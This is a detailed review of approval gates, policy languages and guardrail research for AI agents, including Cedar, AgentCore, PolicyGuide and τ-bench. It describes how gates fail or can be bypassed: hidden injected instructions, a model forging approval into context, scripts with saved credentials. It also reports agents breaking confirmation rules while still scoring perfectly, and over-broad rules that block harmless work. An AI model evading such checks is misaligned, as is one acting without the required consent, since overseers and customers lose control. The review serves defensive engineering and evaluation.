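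*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written AgentSpec rules on code and household robots. On code, the rules caught 37 of 38 dangerous runs but also flagged 31 harmless ones, so nearly half of the alarms were false. On household robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 dangerous runs.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Ma and colleagues had a model write harmless programs that resembled the dangerous ones, which makes false alarms more likely. Their robot tasks came from SafeAgentBench, as in the original study, but they collected new runs and labelled them themselves. Still, a gap this large suggests that a perfect score on one set of runs can depend heavily on that set. AgentSpec's three creators also co-wrote *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that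 the rules were very strong in the setting they were written for. However, the rules did not transfer to other settings, blocked a lot of harmless work with some models, and missed harm that built up from permitted steps.

AutoSpec tries to repair rules by learning from people's judgements. Its software collects the cases where a person disagreed with a rule's result, then searches for predicates that separate the false alarms from the missed dangers. In one example, a rule flags every program that contacts the internet. People mark nine of the flagged programs as safe. All nine were installing ordinary software packages, so the software adds an exception. It then finds a missed program that reads passwords and contacts an outside computer, and adds a rule for that combination.

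These changes raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, from 0.70 to 0.98 for code and from 0.49 to 0.93 for robots. In a separate test on tasks held back from learning, the scores were 0.96 and 0.84. Ma and colleagues suggest learning from the approvals and refusals that agents already collect, although their experiments used runs that people had labelled by hand. Everyday approvals would be riskier to learn from, because an employee who clicked "approve" by reflex would be teaching the software to stop asking about dangerous actions.

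### Rules written by a model

Someone still has to write the predicates, and Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. They gave OpenAI's o1 a description of each agent and three sample rules. For code and robots, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. For robots, the rules had 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. For cars, where o1 saw no example cases, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

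A recall of 70.96% means that about 29 of every 100 dangerous actions ran without an alarm. In an approval gate, those 29 would never reach the reviewer, who therefore couldn't stop them. The missed cases included a kettle filled with wine, which o1's code did not recognise as unsafe to heat, and a lighted candle held by the robot, which the code did not detect. The rules also blocked safe actions. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including onto houseplants.

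The paper is inconsistent about what its 95.56% figure for robots measures. The abstract calls it precision, but one table gives it as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would make it recall.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when a model turns a company's written policy into rules. Their software found structural defects in 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and in 7 of 53 for a shop. The shop's policy required the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that log customers in, until the customer had logged in, so no conversation could have got past it. For the airline, the model required the customer's confirmation before eight tools that only look things up or do calculations.

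A program can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead wrote a rule that banned payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

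A rule that never fires is less likely to attract complaints than one that blocks too much. Yu and colleagues also found rules of this kind, where the predicate looked for an input called "recipient" but the tool used a different name. The predicate found nothing and returned false, so the call went through. In a test with a workplace messaging system, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded while the rules had this defect. An automatic repair stopped all 15 but made the rules so broad that the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57% to 14%.

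To limit this danger, Yu and colleagues prefer rules that require a fact before an action can run, since a missing fact then blocks the action. The bank-transfer rule has the same advantage because its exclamation mark negates the predicate. If the list of relatives fails to load and the predicate returns false, the user still gets a question. If the rule instead used a predicate called "is_stranger" with no exclamation mark, the same failure would let the transfer go through without one.

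With the repaired rules in place, the share of an airline agent's changes that broke company policy fell from 66% to 3%. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own gates on the same benchmark.

### The Command Gate theorem

These results are all measured rates, but a bank might want a guarantee. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) offer one in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They argue that no amount of training can make a model reliably ignore instructions that attackers hide in a document the agent reads. Their design therefore treats the model as untrustworthy and puts a "Command Gate" between it and its tools.

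The developer lists the types of action the agent may take and the inputs each one accepts. The model then proposes an action from the list. A function σ takes the action, its inputs and the context, such as who the user is, and returns "allow" or "deny". The function can be written in ordinary code or in a policy language such as Cedar. If it returns "allow", trusted software makes the tool call.

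By the theorem, if σ is correctly implemented, nothing the model writes can cause an action to run if the action is unlisted or σ returns "deny" for it. "Correctly implemented" means that σ always gives the same answer to the same inputs, every action passes through it, and it is not itself a language model. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because an action can run only through the gate, the gate runs only what σ allows, and the model cannot change σ. In practice, the guarantee depends on whether a real system meets these conditions. Bhattarai and Vu set targets for testing such a system, including blocking fewer than 5% of harmless actions, but they report no measurements.

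The function has no "ask" verdict. Instead, Bhattarai and Vu make the user's confirmation a separate action that a policy can require before a sensitive one. The approval then becomes part of the context, so the guarantee is useful only if the context is true. If the model could write "the user has approved this transfer" into the context, σ would allow the transfer, and the theorem would still hold. Yu and colleagues prevent this by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. Each confirmation also covers only one attempt, so a retry needs a new one.

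AgentSpec's coverage is incomplete because it checks only actions that pass through the agent's framework. If the agent also had a script with a saved password for the payment system, it could pay a refund without triggering the rule. Code-writing agents pose a further problem because the single action "run this program" can contain thousands of operations. Bhattarai and Vu exclude free-form execution from their list of actions, so their guarantee doesn't cover operations inside programs like those in AgentSpec's code test unless each operation must pass its own gate.

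**Correct predicates.** The theorem requires the code to compute σ faithfully, but σ can still be a bad policy. A gate that recognised relatives by first name would satisfy the theorem but approve a payment to a stranger with the same name as a relative. Some policies also have no exact test. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block every forbidden output of a language model and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. "No refund over $100" meets this condition because a program can compare the two amounts, but nobody has an algorithm that can decide whether an output meets a policy of "nothing harmful".

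Developers can often replace a vague rule with an exact one, but this changes the rule's meaning. Hong and colleagues discuss a policy that an agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", which is easy to enforce but would turn away a customer who wrote "can I get something for my trouble?" Checking the form of an action also has limits, because, as *AgentTrust* (2026) points out, a harmless command and a malicious one can look the same and differ only in where they send data, how much they cover or what they contain.

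A gate blocks only the harmful actions its rules anticipate. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful. Many developers also have no good list of dangers to start from. Of 80 safety and security tests for agents that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 68 gave the agent either no rules or only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) concludes that when harm depends on how someone interprets a permitted action, prevention has to come from the model's training and monitoring.

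The default verdict matters a lot for dangers that nobody predicted. The Command Gate refuses any type of action not on its list, whereas AgentSpec runs any action that no rule covers. A rule writer could reverse AgentSpec's default with one rule that triggers before every action and sends anything outside a list of known safe actions to the user for inspection. The user would then have to review every harmless action missing from the list. The rule would still miss a listed action in dangerous circumstances, such as heating a kettle full of wine.

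## Approval tiers in company systems: Amazon's AgentCore and a Kubernetes gateway

An AgentSpec rule applies inside one agent's framework, but a company may have dozens of agents, built by different teams, and need the same refund limit for all of them. A common design puts a gateway between the agents and their tools, keeps the rules there, and sorts actions into tiers by how much human attention they get.

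Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells such a gateway and publishes advice on approval tiers. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three tiers. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without review. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and also run, but the system notifies an operator. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person's approval.

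A second guide, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. It lets agents read data on their own, but calls for a reviewer even for low-risk changes, and for tighter approval of deletions, outside messages and financial transactions. The shop's agent would need a reviewer to change a delivery address, which it could probably do alone under the first guide, and stricter approval to issue a $40 refund. A shop with thousands of small refunds would probably prefer the first guide to avoid approval fatigue.

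Software has to assign each action to a tier. AWS advises against relying on a language model that has read the untrusted material behind the request, because an attacker's text could cause the model to rate the request as low-risk. Fixed rules should decide the tier, and a model should at most suggest one for the rules to check. The rules can also use circumstances such as the time of day or the number of recent requests, so a refund at 3 a.m. that follows eleven others could move up a tier.

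### A refund rule in Cedar

AWS tells its customers to write the tiers in Cedar, an open-source language it developed for permission rules. The rules run in AgentCore, AWS's service for deploying agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), AgentCore's policy feature left its trial phase on 3 March 2026. The AgentCore gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against the company's policies, which security staff can edit without changing the agent's code.

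For the shop, two policies might look like this, with Amazon's long identifiers shortened:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 100 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.input.card != "original" };
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway in front of the tool. The "when" part can refer to the inputs of the tool call or details from the caller's login.

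According to AWS, Cedar allows a call only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. A $40 refund to the original card goes through. A $400 refund fails because no policy permits it, and a $40 refund to a new card fails because it matches the "forbid" policy as well as the "permit" one. The order of the policies makes no difference, so Cedar avoids the problem of moving rules between Claude Code and Docker.

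The policies are only as reliable as the facts they use. Cedar can rely on the refund amount in the tool call because the tool pays whatever amount Cedar checked. But AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a policy that blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it reads that date from the tool call, which the model wrote. If the model put last week's date on a year-old order, Cedar would allow the refund. To prevent this, the refund tool would have to look up the date itself. The model can't alter facts from the caller's login, such as a customer's membership level, so they don't have this weakness.

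### Adding "ask" to a language without it

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lists only two effects, permit and forbid, so Cedar cannot return "ask a person". The autonomous tier is a permit, and the notify tier is a permit plus a message that some other software sends. The approve tier needs additional components around Cedar.

The shop could create a second tool called "request a large refund" and permit the agent to use it. The tool would start an approval process that pays the customer after an employee says yes. The shop could not just leave an action without a permit and wait for the agent to try it, because when an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policies would always deny. AWS presents this as a safety feature, since a model can't misuse a tool it isn't shown, but it also means that the agent would never propose the action to anyone.

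Bedrock Agents, another AWS service, has two built-in ways to ask for approval. With "user confirmation", the service pauses and gives the application the name and inputs of the call to show the user. With "return of control", the application receives the call itself and can check, change or reject it. AWS recommends both when the application's user is also the approver.

AgentCore also accepts policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. AWS explains that ordinary Cedar policies check only the current request. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says a Dogwood policy can allow a transfer only if someone granted an approval earlier in the session. The policy can still only allow or deny a request, so other software has to ask a person for approval, but the gateway can then check that it was granted.

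In an example policy from AWS, an agent may transfer money only if it looked up the receiving account's balance within the past hour, and the policy checks that the account numbers in the lookup and the transfer match. A refund policy that required only "an approval within the past hour" would let an agent use approval for a $40 refund to issue a $400 one, which hash-bound approvals prevent. The approval must also come from a tool that the agent can't call, or the agent could approve its own refund.

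### Checking policies before they take effect

Because Cedar has no loops and stores no information between requests, software can translate a policy into a mathematical formula and prove things about every possible request. This would be much harder with a rule written in an ordinary programming language.

AgentCore first compares each policy with a list of the tools and their inputs. This should catch a policy that refers to an input called "recipient" when the tool uses another name, the defect that let 15 attacks through in the tests by Yu and colleagues. A program called Cedar Analysis then looks for logical errors. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits a refund only if the customer is both a Gold and a Platinum member, which is impossible. In another, one policy permits Gold refunds under $100 while a second forbids Gold refunds under $500, so no Gold customer can get a refund.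 If an administrator tries to attach faulty policies like these to a gateway, the operation fails and returns an explanation.

Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a shop gives no bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone changes the rule to block the discount only on limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the policy look stricter. The software labels the new version "more permissive". A company could use this label to require a second signature on any change that loosens a rule.

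Like the structural checks by Yu and colleagues, these proofs can't catch a valid policy with the wrong meaning, such as one that sets a limit of $1,000 instead of $100. AgentCore also lets people describe a rule in plain English and has a model translate it into Cedar. AWS says checking the translations significantly improves their accuracy, but gives no figures.

According to InfoQ (2026), Cedar's formal analysis tools do not work on Dogwood's history conditions, which is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A shop that requires an approval before each large refund therefore cannot use those tools on any set of policies that includes this rule. AWS's *Temporal policies* does describe a mode that records a policy's decisions without enforcing them, so the shop could first test the rule for a week and count how many legitimate refunds it would have blocked.

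### Four kinds of action in three environments

The tiers described so far depend on the action and its inputs. In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design, they also depend on the environment where the action happens. Programmers try out changes in a development environment and rehearse them in staging, while production serves real customers.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
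| Observe, such as reading logs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Propose, such as drafting a change | Runs | Runs | Runs, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act, such as restarting a program | Runs | Runs, and someone gets a notice | Waits for approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a program | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Blocked |

The "propose" row is a different kind of approval gate, in which the agent's work ends once it writes a pull request, a suggested edit to the files that describe how the system should look. A person can read and accept the edit the next day. Other software then applies it and keeps a history so that it can be undone. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a "propose" version of every "act" tool, so that most repairs can be made this way.

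Deletions in production are a hard deny. Kubernetes itself enforces this block, so it should hold even if an agent uses a stolen password to bypass the gateway.

In the paper's worked example, an alert reports errors in a shop's checkout program. A read-only agent summarises the logs for a second agent, which proposes a restart. Because the program is in production, the gateway holds the request until the engineer on duty approves it. Kubernetes then checks the restart against its own rules before carrying it out.

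The gateway can hold the call because its sample rules are written in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent policy engine. A Rego rule can return several pieces of information, and the sample returns one field for "allowed" and another for "needs approval". The paper names Cedar as an alternative engine, but a company using Cedar would have to produce the second field some other way.

The paper's sample rules do not match its table. The table lets an agent restart a program freely in development, but the Rego sample has a restart rule only for production, so the gateway refuses restarts in development. A second sample blocks agents from deleting programs in every environment, although the table allows deletion with approval in two of them. Both mistakes make the rules stricter than the table, and the paper calls its samples illustrative, but the mismatch shows how easily enforced rules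 can drift from the tiers that managers agreed on. The paper reports no measurements, but it proposes that future studies count the approval requests per incident and measure how long the answers take.

### "Approve" as a third verdict

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy engine with three verdicts: allow, deny and approve. The paper comes from SuperAgentX, a company that builds software for AI agents. A policy that returns "approve" names the role that must approve the request, such as the finance director for a purchase of more than 1,000,000. When several policies of equal priority match, deny overrides approve, and approve overrides allow. If none match, the engine denies the request. The shop could make its rule about new cards an "approve" policy, which would send the request for a $40 refund to a new card to an employee for approval.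 It wouldn't need a second tool to do this.

In two of the paper's examples, the approval tier depends on the direction of the action. A bank's fraud agent may put a temporary hold on a payment, but needs a fraud officer's approval to reject the payment permanently or block the account. At a gas terminal, an agent may stop a transfer at once when validated sensors detect a leak, but only the control-room supervisor can approve a restart. Waiting for approval to stop the transfer would be dangerous, but it is sensible before a restart, even though both actions involve the same valve.

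Raghav and colleagues built a prototype that returned the right verdict in all nine tests of its decision logic. The median decision took about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 policies and 17 milliseconds with 5,000. On the team's own benchmark of 1,400 business scenarios, the engine was right 94.1% of the time and wrong in about 83 cases. The paper does not report how many of these errors allowed a forbidden action and how many blocked a harmless one, so the accuracy figure is a weak measure of safety. The tests also did not include people answering the approval requests.

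The prototype has a weak point before the engine applies any policies, because a language model must first turn the user's request into a standard action, such as "read" on the sales database. If the model turned "clear out the old customer records" into a read, the engine would check a deletion against the policies for reading. The paper reports a single test of this step. The caller's identity, at least, comes from the application, not the model.

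Like AgentSpec, the engine checks only the actions that pass through it. Raghav and colleagues recommend listing every route by which an agent could affect anything outside its boundary, and marking each one as checked, blocked or an accepted risk. This is good advice for any of the gateways here.

### Budgets and circuit breakers

Tiers apply to one action at a time. To cap the total, Podala Narasimha proposes budgets for each agent and session that limit tool calls, changes within a period, the text the model processes, and the money spent.

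A circuit breaker is a pause condition that responds to signs of trouble. In the Kubernetes design, any of three events trips it and hands the incident to a person:

- The agent has repeatedly tried and failed to repair the same thing.
- The gateway has repeatedly denied the agent's calls.
- A change has not improved the problem that prompted it.

An agent might keep restarting a program that is failing because of a fault in a separate database. Each restart looks reasonable, but together they make the outage worse. The third event could stop the agent after one useless restart, whereas the first would need several. A run of denials may mean an attacker is steering the agent, although a badly written policy would produce the same pattern. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker, but gives no data on how common they are and no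 numerical threshold for "repeatedly".

A sample policy from Raghav and colleagues requires approval from a research oversight role when three conditions all hold: more than 12 failures in a row, more than 2,000,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text), and at least one attempt to go outside the task's limits. An agent that failed 500 times while staying within its limits would not trigger this requirement. The paper presents the policy as a possible extension, and the prototype's tests did not cover it.

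In AgentCore, Dogwood policies can block an action after a set number of runs or keep a running total under a budget. Each policy covers only one session, so, like AgentSpec's rules about a single run, it can't total refunds across conversations. InfoQ warns that a policy that looks correct for calls made in sequence can fail when an agent makes several at once. With a budget of $100, two $90 refunds sent together might both pass before the system had recorded either. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, AWS previewed dollar limits for its Bedrock service in December 2026, but these cap what a company spends on running models and would not limit refunds.

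### Reviewers, escalation and overrides

When a call needs approval in AWS's design for separate reviewers, a workflow service called Step Functions issues a token, a unique code for that request, and pauses. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with the reviewer's answer. The application holds the credentials that restart the workflow, so the reviewer never handles them.

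AWS recommends giving the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. This can be too much for an email, so the system stores the material and sends a link that soon expires. However, a page of fluent reasoning may strengthen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and AWS offers no evidence on which way of presenting the material leads to better decisions.

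If the first reviewer doesn't answer in time, the workflow can notify a second reviewer, then a manager, and in most cases finally block the action. AWS also suggests monitoring queue length, since a growing backlog means the company has put too many actions in the approve tier or has too few reviewers. If an agent's main process on AgentCore does nothing but wait for the reviewer, it stops answering the service's health checks, and AWS ends the session after 15 minutes.

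A reviewer may want to give a routine action standing approval instead of approving it each time. AWS accepts this if the approval covers a specific command, set of inputs or resource, and if someone can review and revoke it. It advises against approving every future action of a type, and suggests that high-risk actions should either be ineligible for standing approval or need renewed approval at intervals.

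Emergency overrides get much less attention. AWS's two guides explain how to escalate a request but not who may lift a block during a crisis. In Cedar, a forbid always overrides a permit, so someone would have to change the policy. Raghav and colleagues write that their engine considers a policy's priority before its verdict, so a high-priority "allow" could override a "deny" during an incident. But their policy format has no priority field, and none of their nine tests covers this case. Podala Narasimha's emergency measure is a kill switch, which stops an agent rather than lifting a block. It revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its program, cuts its network connection and ends its sessions, and the company should rehearse using it. A company that adopted any of these systems would have to write its own rule for who can override a block and for how long.

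The audit record lets a company check all this later. AWS lists the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the action, the decision, the reasons and any escalation among its contents. The workflow service records that a request paused and resumed, but the approval application has to add who decided and why. Raghav and colleagues give each policy an identifier so the record can show which policy caused the pause. Podala Narasimha would link the original alert, the model's calls, the approval and the final change in a single trace. A company can check these records for signs of reviewer fatigue, such as someone approving every request within two seconds, and then move some actions to a lower tier.

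### Actions that the application defines and checks

A central gateway applies the company's rules but has little information about each application. It can check that a refund is under $100, but not that the refund is for the right customer. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) instead have each application define its own actions. They built this system into a business application for managing clients and tasks.

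The developers write a typed action contract for each action. The contract lists the inputs and their types, the permission a user needs, the checks on the inputs and the code that carries out the action. A contract for creating a client, for instance, reuses the rules that already apply when an employee fills in the form by hand. When a user asks the agent for something, the system works through these steps:

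1. It shows the model only the actions that this user may perform. If a permission check fails with an error, the system leaves that action out.
2. The model chooses an action and fills in the inputs.
3. The system checks the inputs and tells the model exactly which ones are missing or wrong.
4. If a name matches several records, the system returns the candidates so that the user can choose.
5. For sensitive or multi-step plans, the system shows the planned actions and waits. The user can confirm the plan, remove single actions or cancel it.
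6. The application runs its own code, with its usual permission checks.

The checks reuse the application's existing rules, so nobody has to keep a separate set of policies consistent with them. But a company with twenty applications would need contracts in all twenty, and it would have to add any new refund limit to each one that pays refunds.

Sohail and Haider tested the system on 25 tasks in a copy of the application without real customer data. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, and ran each task once with all safeguards on. They then ran each task again with permission filtering, input checks and confirmation off.

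| Result | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous names that led to a question | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Attempts to reach another workspace that the system blocked | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

In one of the two unsafe changes, the agent attached a note to the wrong client, and in the other it applied data to a client it had misidentified. The application's own checks allowed both because the user had permission and the inputs were valid. A Cedar policy about amounts and permissions would have missed these errors too. Even with the new safeguards off, the application blocked all three actions that the user had no permission for, so a company with good existing checks already has much of the protection.

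The agent also completed fewer tasks with the safeguards off. The eight failures came from the four tasks with ambiguous names, the three multi-step tasks and one routine task. Sohail and Haider think the pause for confirmation kept the multi-step tasks orderly, because without it the agent sent all the steps in quick succession. If the problem was that an invoice request went out before the client's record existed, running the steps in order would have solved it without a person. Detailed error messages also helped. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, the error message listed the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them. Without that message, the model guessed twice before it succeeded.

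The researchers ran each task once, so a difference of two unsafe changes could easily be chance. They argue that checks enforced by code don't need repeated runs, which is reasonable for permission filtering but does not apply to the ambiguous names, where the result depended on the model. They also predicted that removing each safeguard would cause its own type of failure and count this as confirmed, but they switched off all three together and left the separate tests for later. Their claim that the system is 13.5 times faster than manual work compares its measured times with industry estimates, as they did not time anyone doing the tasks by hand.

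The confirmation step held all six plans it was supposed to hold, but the paper does not report whether users would notice a wrong client in the list of planned actions.

### Use in companies

There is little evidence of use outside the laboratory. Sohail and Haider's system runs in a working business application, but their published results come from the test copy. According to KPMG research they cite, companies expanding their use of agents require human oversight, which shows demand for approval gates but not how well they work.

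Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents inside a sandbox, is adopting Cedar, partly because software can reliably compare two Cedar policies (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*). AWS is also extending the approach with a new service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Both developments concern blocking actions rather than asking a person to approve them. In its announcement and guides, AWS does not report how many companies use the approve tier, what share of actions reaches a reviewer, or how often reviewers refuse.

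## Customer confirmation in service workflows: τ-bench and PolicyGuide

Company gateways mostly send approval requests to employees, but in customer service the customer often has to approve the action. An airline's policy may require its agent to describe a flight change and get the customer's agreement before updating the booking. The update is then a user-gated stage, and approval depends on a conversation in which the customer may misunderstand the offer, ask for two things at once or give a qualified yes.

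### The confirmation rule in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, and several later studies have built on it. The agent acts as an employee of an online shop or an airline. It has a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and it talks to a customer simulated by another language model. The customer follows instructions that the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

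Both policies require confirmation before any change to the database. Under the airline's policy, the agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". The code does not enforce this rule. For example, the shop's exchange tool checks that the order has arrived, that the new items are in stock and that the payment method belongs to the customer. Its description includes an instruction to ask for a yes, but the code does not check whether the model asked.

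Even when a customer does confirm an action, the confirmation may not prevent a mistake. In one conversation, the simulated customer wanted a dimmer lamp, preferably one with a mains adapter. The agent chose the wrong lamp, and the customer accepted it without checking its features. In another, the agent did not mention that the shop allows only one exchange per order. The customer, unaware of the limit, agreed to exchange one item and could then no longer exchange the second. A useful confirmation request therefore has to include the consequences of the action as well as its details.

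### Full marks without asking

Yao and colleagues score each conversation as r = r_action × r_output, where both factors are 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount of $54.04. Neither factor depends on whether the customer confirmed the action, and they acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without asking and still score 1. Each script has only one correct outcome, so an agent that correctly guesses what the customer wants scores as well as one that asks.

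*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on a later version of the test, and found at least one broken rule in 48 of them. That count covers rules of any kind, not just those on confirmation. Across all the Claude conversations in the study, the most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. That is often harmless, but an agent that writes "shall I go ahead?" and makes the change in the same turn has not waited for the answer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct result reached by breaking mandatory rules.

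τ-bench also measures consistency, which matters to a company that handles the same request thousands of times. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This estimates the chance that k runs in a row all succeed, and the benchmark averages it over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^4 of 0.

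In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% in the shop and 35% at the airline, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. Removing the policy from its prompt lowered the shop score by only about four points, which suggests that the model was mostly relying on common sense. Scores have since risen a lot. Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* leaderboard with 79.9% at the end of October 2026. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host them, so the score partly reflects the host.

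Newer versions of the test are harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have to do some things themselves, such as turning off airplane mode. The tested models solved between 34% and 49% of these tasks, around 20 points lower than when the agent controlled everything. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank with rules spread over about 700 documents, and the best models succeeded in about 25.5% of attempts. Even with the necessary documents in the prompt, the best models reach only about 40%, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). Success on the telephone and bank tasks is still judged by the final state.

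The telephone company's policy does require a more reliable form of consent for overdue bills. The agent sends a payment request and may take the money only after the customer accepts it. The agent must then check that the bill's status has changed to "paid" before telling the customer that the payment went through. Software can check whether a request was accepted more easily than it can interpret a "yes" in a conversation.

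### How PolicyGuide tracks a request

AgentSpec and Cedar apply their rules when the agent proposes an action. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) instead tracks the whole conversation and guides the agent towards the next required step.

Before the agent goes into service, a language model turns the written policy into a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as identifying the customer, and has a condition that shows when the step is complete. Arrows lead to the steps that may follow. The graph has an authorization node for every tool the policy lets the agent use to change the database. The tool's prerequisites come before this node, and a check of the result comes after it. The airline's graph has 158 nodes. The researchers checked the graphs against the policies but did not edit them.

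During the conversation, a second model called the verifier runs each time the customer sends a message, before the agent replies:

1. It compares the conversation with a saved list of open requests. A new request starts at the beginning of the graph, and a continuing one keeps its place. The verifier drops requests that the customer has abandoned and merges duplicates.
2. It moves each request forward from its saved position and stops at the first step that is not complete.
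3. It tells the agent what to do about that step, and names the tool to open if the request has met all the prerequisites.
4. Ordinary code saves each request's position, status and authorization for the next turn. It rejects any step or tool that the verifier has invented.

The verifier accepts facts about a booking only from tool results, so a customer can't change a basic economy flight by calling it a flexible ticket. It relies on the customer's own messages for choices and consent. If the agent tries to change the database with a tool that is not open, the software removes the call and runs the verifier again.

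### A flight change, with a change of mind

Suppose a customer has an economy ticket from New York to Seattle on Thursday and wants to fly on Friday instead. The benchmark's airline policy lets the agent change the flight if the cities and the type of trip stay the same, but not if the ticket is basic economy. The customer must also name a card for any price difference. The request should then go through the graph like this:

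| Customer's message | What the verifier tells the agent to do | Flight-change tool |
|---|---|---|
| "I need to fly on Friday instead." | Ask for the customer and reservation numbers | Closed |
| Gives both numbers | Look up the booking, check the ticket type and find Friday's flights | Closed |
| "The 9 a.m. flight, on my credit card." | List the new flight, the price difference and the card, and ask for a yes | Closed |
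| "Yes, but make it the 6 p.m. flight." | List the 6 p.m. flight and its price, and ask again | Closed |
| "Yes." | Change the booking to the 6 p.m. flight | Open |
| "Thanks." | Nothing more, because the tool's result shows that the change worked | Closed |

The fourth message contains the word "yes", so a program that searched for that word would unlock the tool. The verifier, a language model, has to judge that the customer agreed to the 9 a.m. flight but has not yet heard the price of the later one. Kang and colleagues report no separate results for requests that customers change.

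A change made after the customer confirms would be harder to handle. Suppose the customer says yes to the 9 a.m. flight and the verifier opens the tool, but the agent asks about bags before using it. The customer answers, "No bags, and make it 6 p.m." The request's saved position is now past the confirmation step, and the published algorithm only moves a continuing request forwards. To get a second yes, the verifier would have to treat the 6 p.m. flight as a new request. If it didn't, the code would not catch the mistake, because it opens the tool for any change, not just the one the customer approved. A hash of the exact flight, price and card, like the one in the Kubernetes design, would detect that the customer had approved a different booking.

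### Results and cost

Kang and colleagues used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier and ran each task four times. They compared PolicyGuide with an agent that had only the policy in its prompt, and with their earlier system PolicyGuard, in which a second model checks each proposed change against a checklist. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks in which all four runs succeeded.

| Setting | Tasks | Prompt only | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
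|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Shop | 114 | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telephone company | 114 | 19% | 20% | 61% |

Nearly all of PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard comes from the telephone company. The differences in the shop are not statistically significant, nor is PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard at the airline. This may be because 27 of the telephone company's 50 requirements depend on doing things in a certain order, by the researchers' count, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the shop. A shop that only handles simple returns would probably gain little from a workflow graph.

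On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard was stricter than PolicyGuide. It passed all 24 tasks that required the agent to prevent a forbidden change, but only 5 of the 26 that required it to make a permitted one. PolicyGuide passed 22 of the first group and 9 of the second. The same airline graph also helped other models, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48% to 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72% to 78%. With Claude, PolicyGuard reached 78% too.

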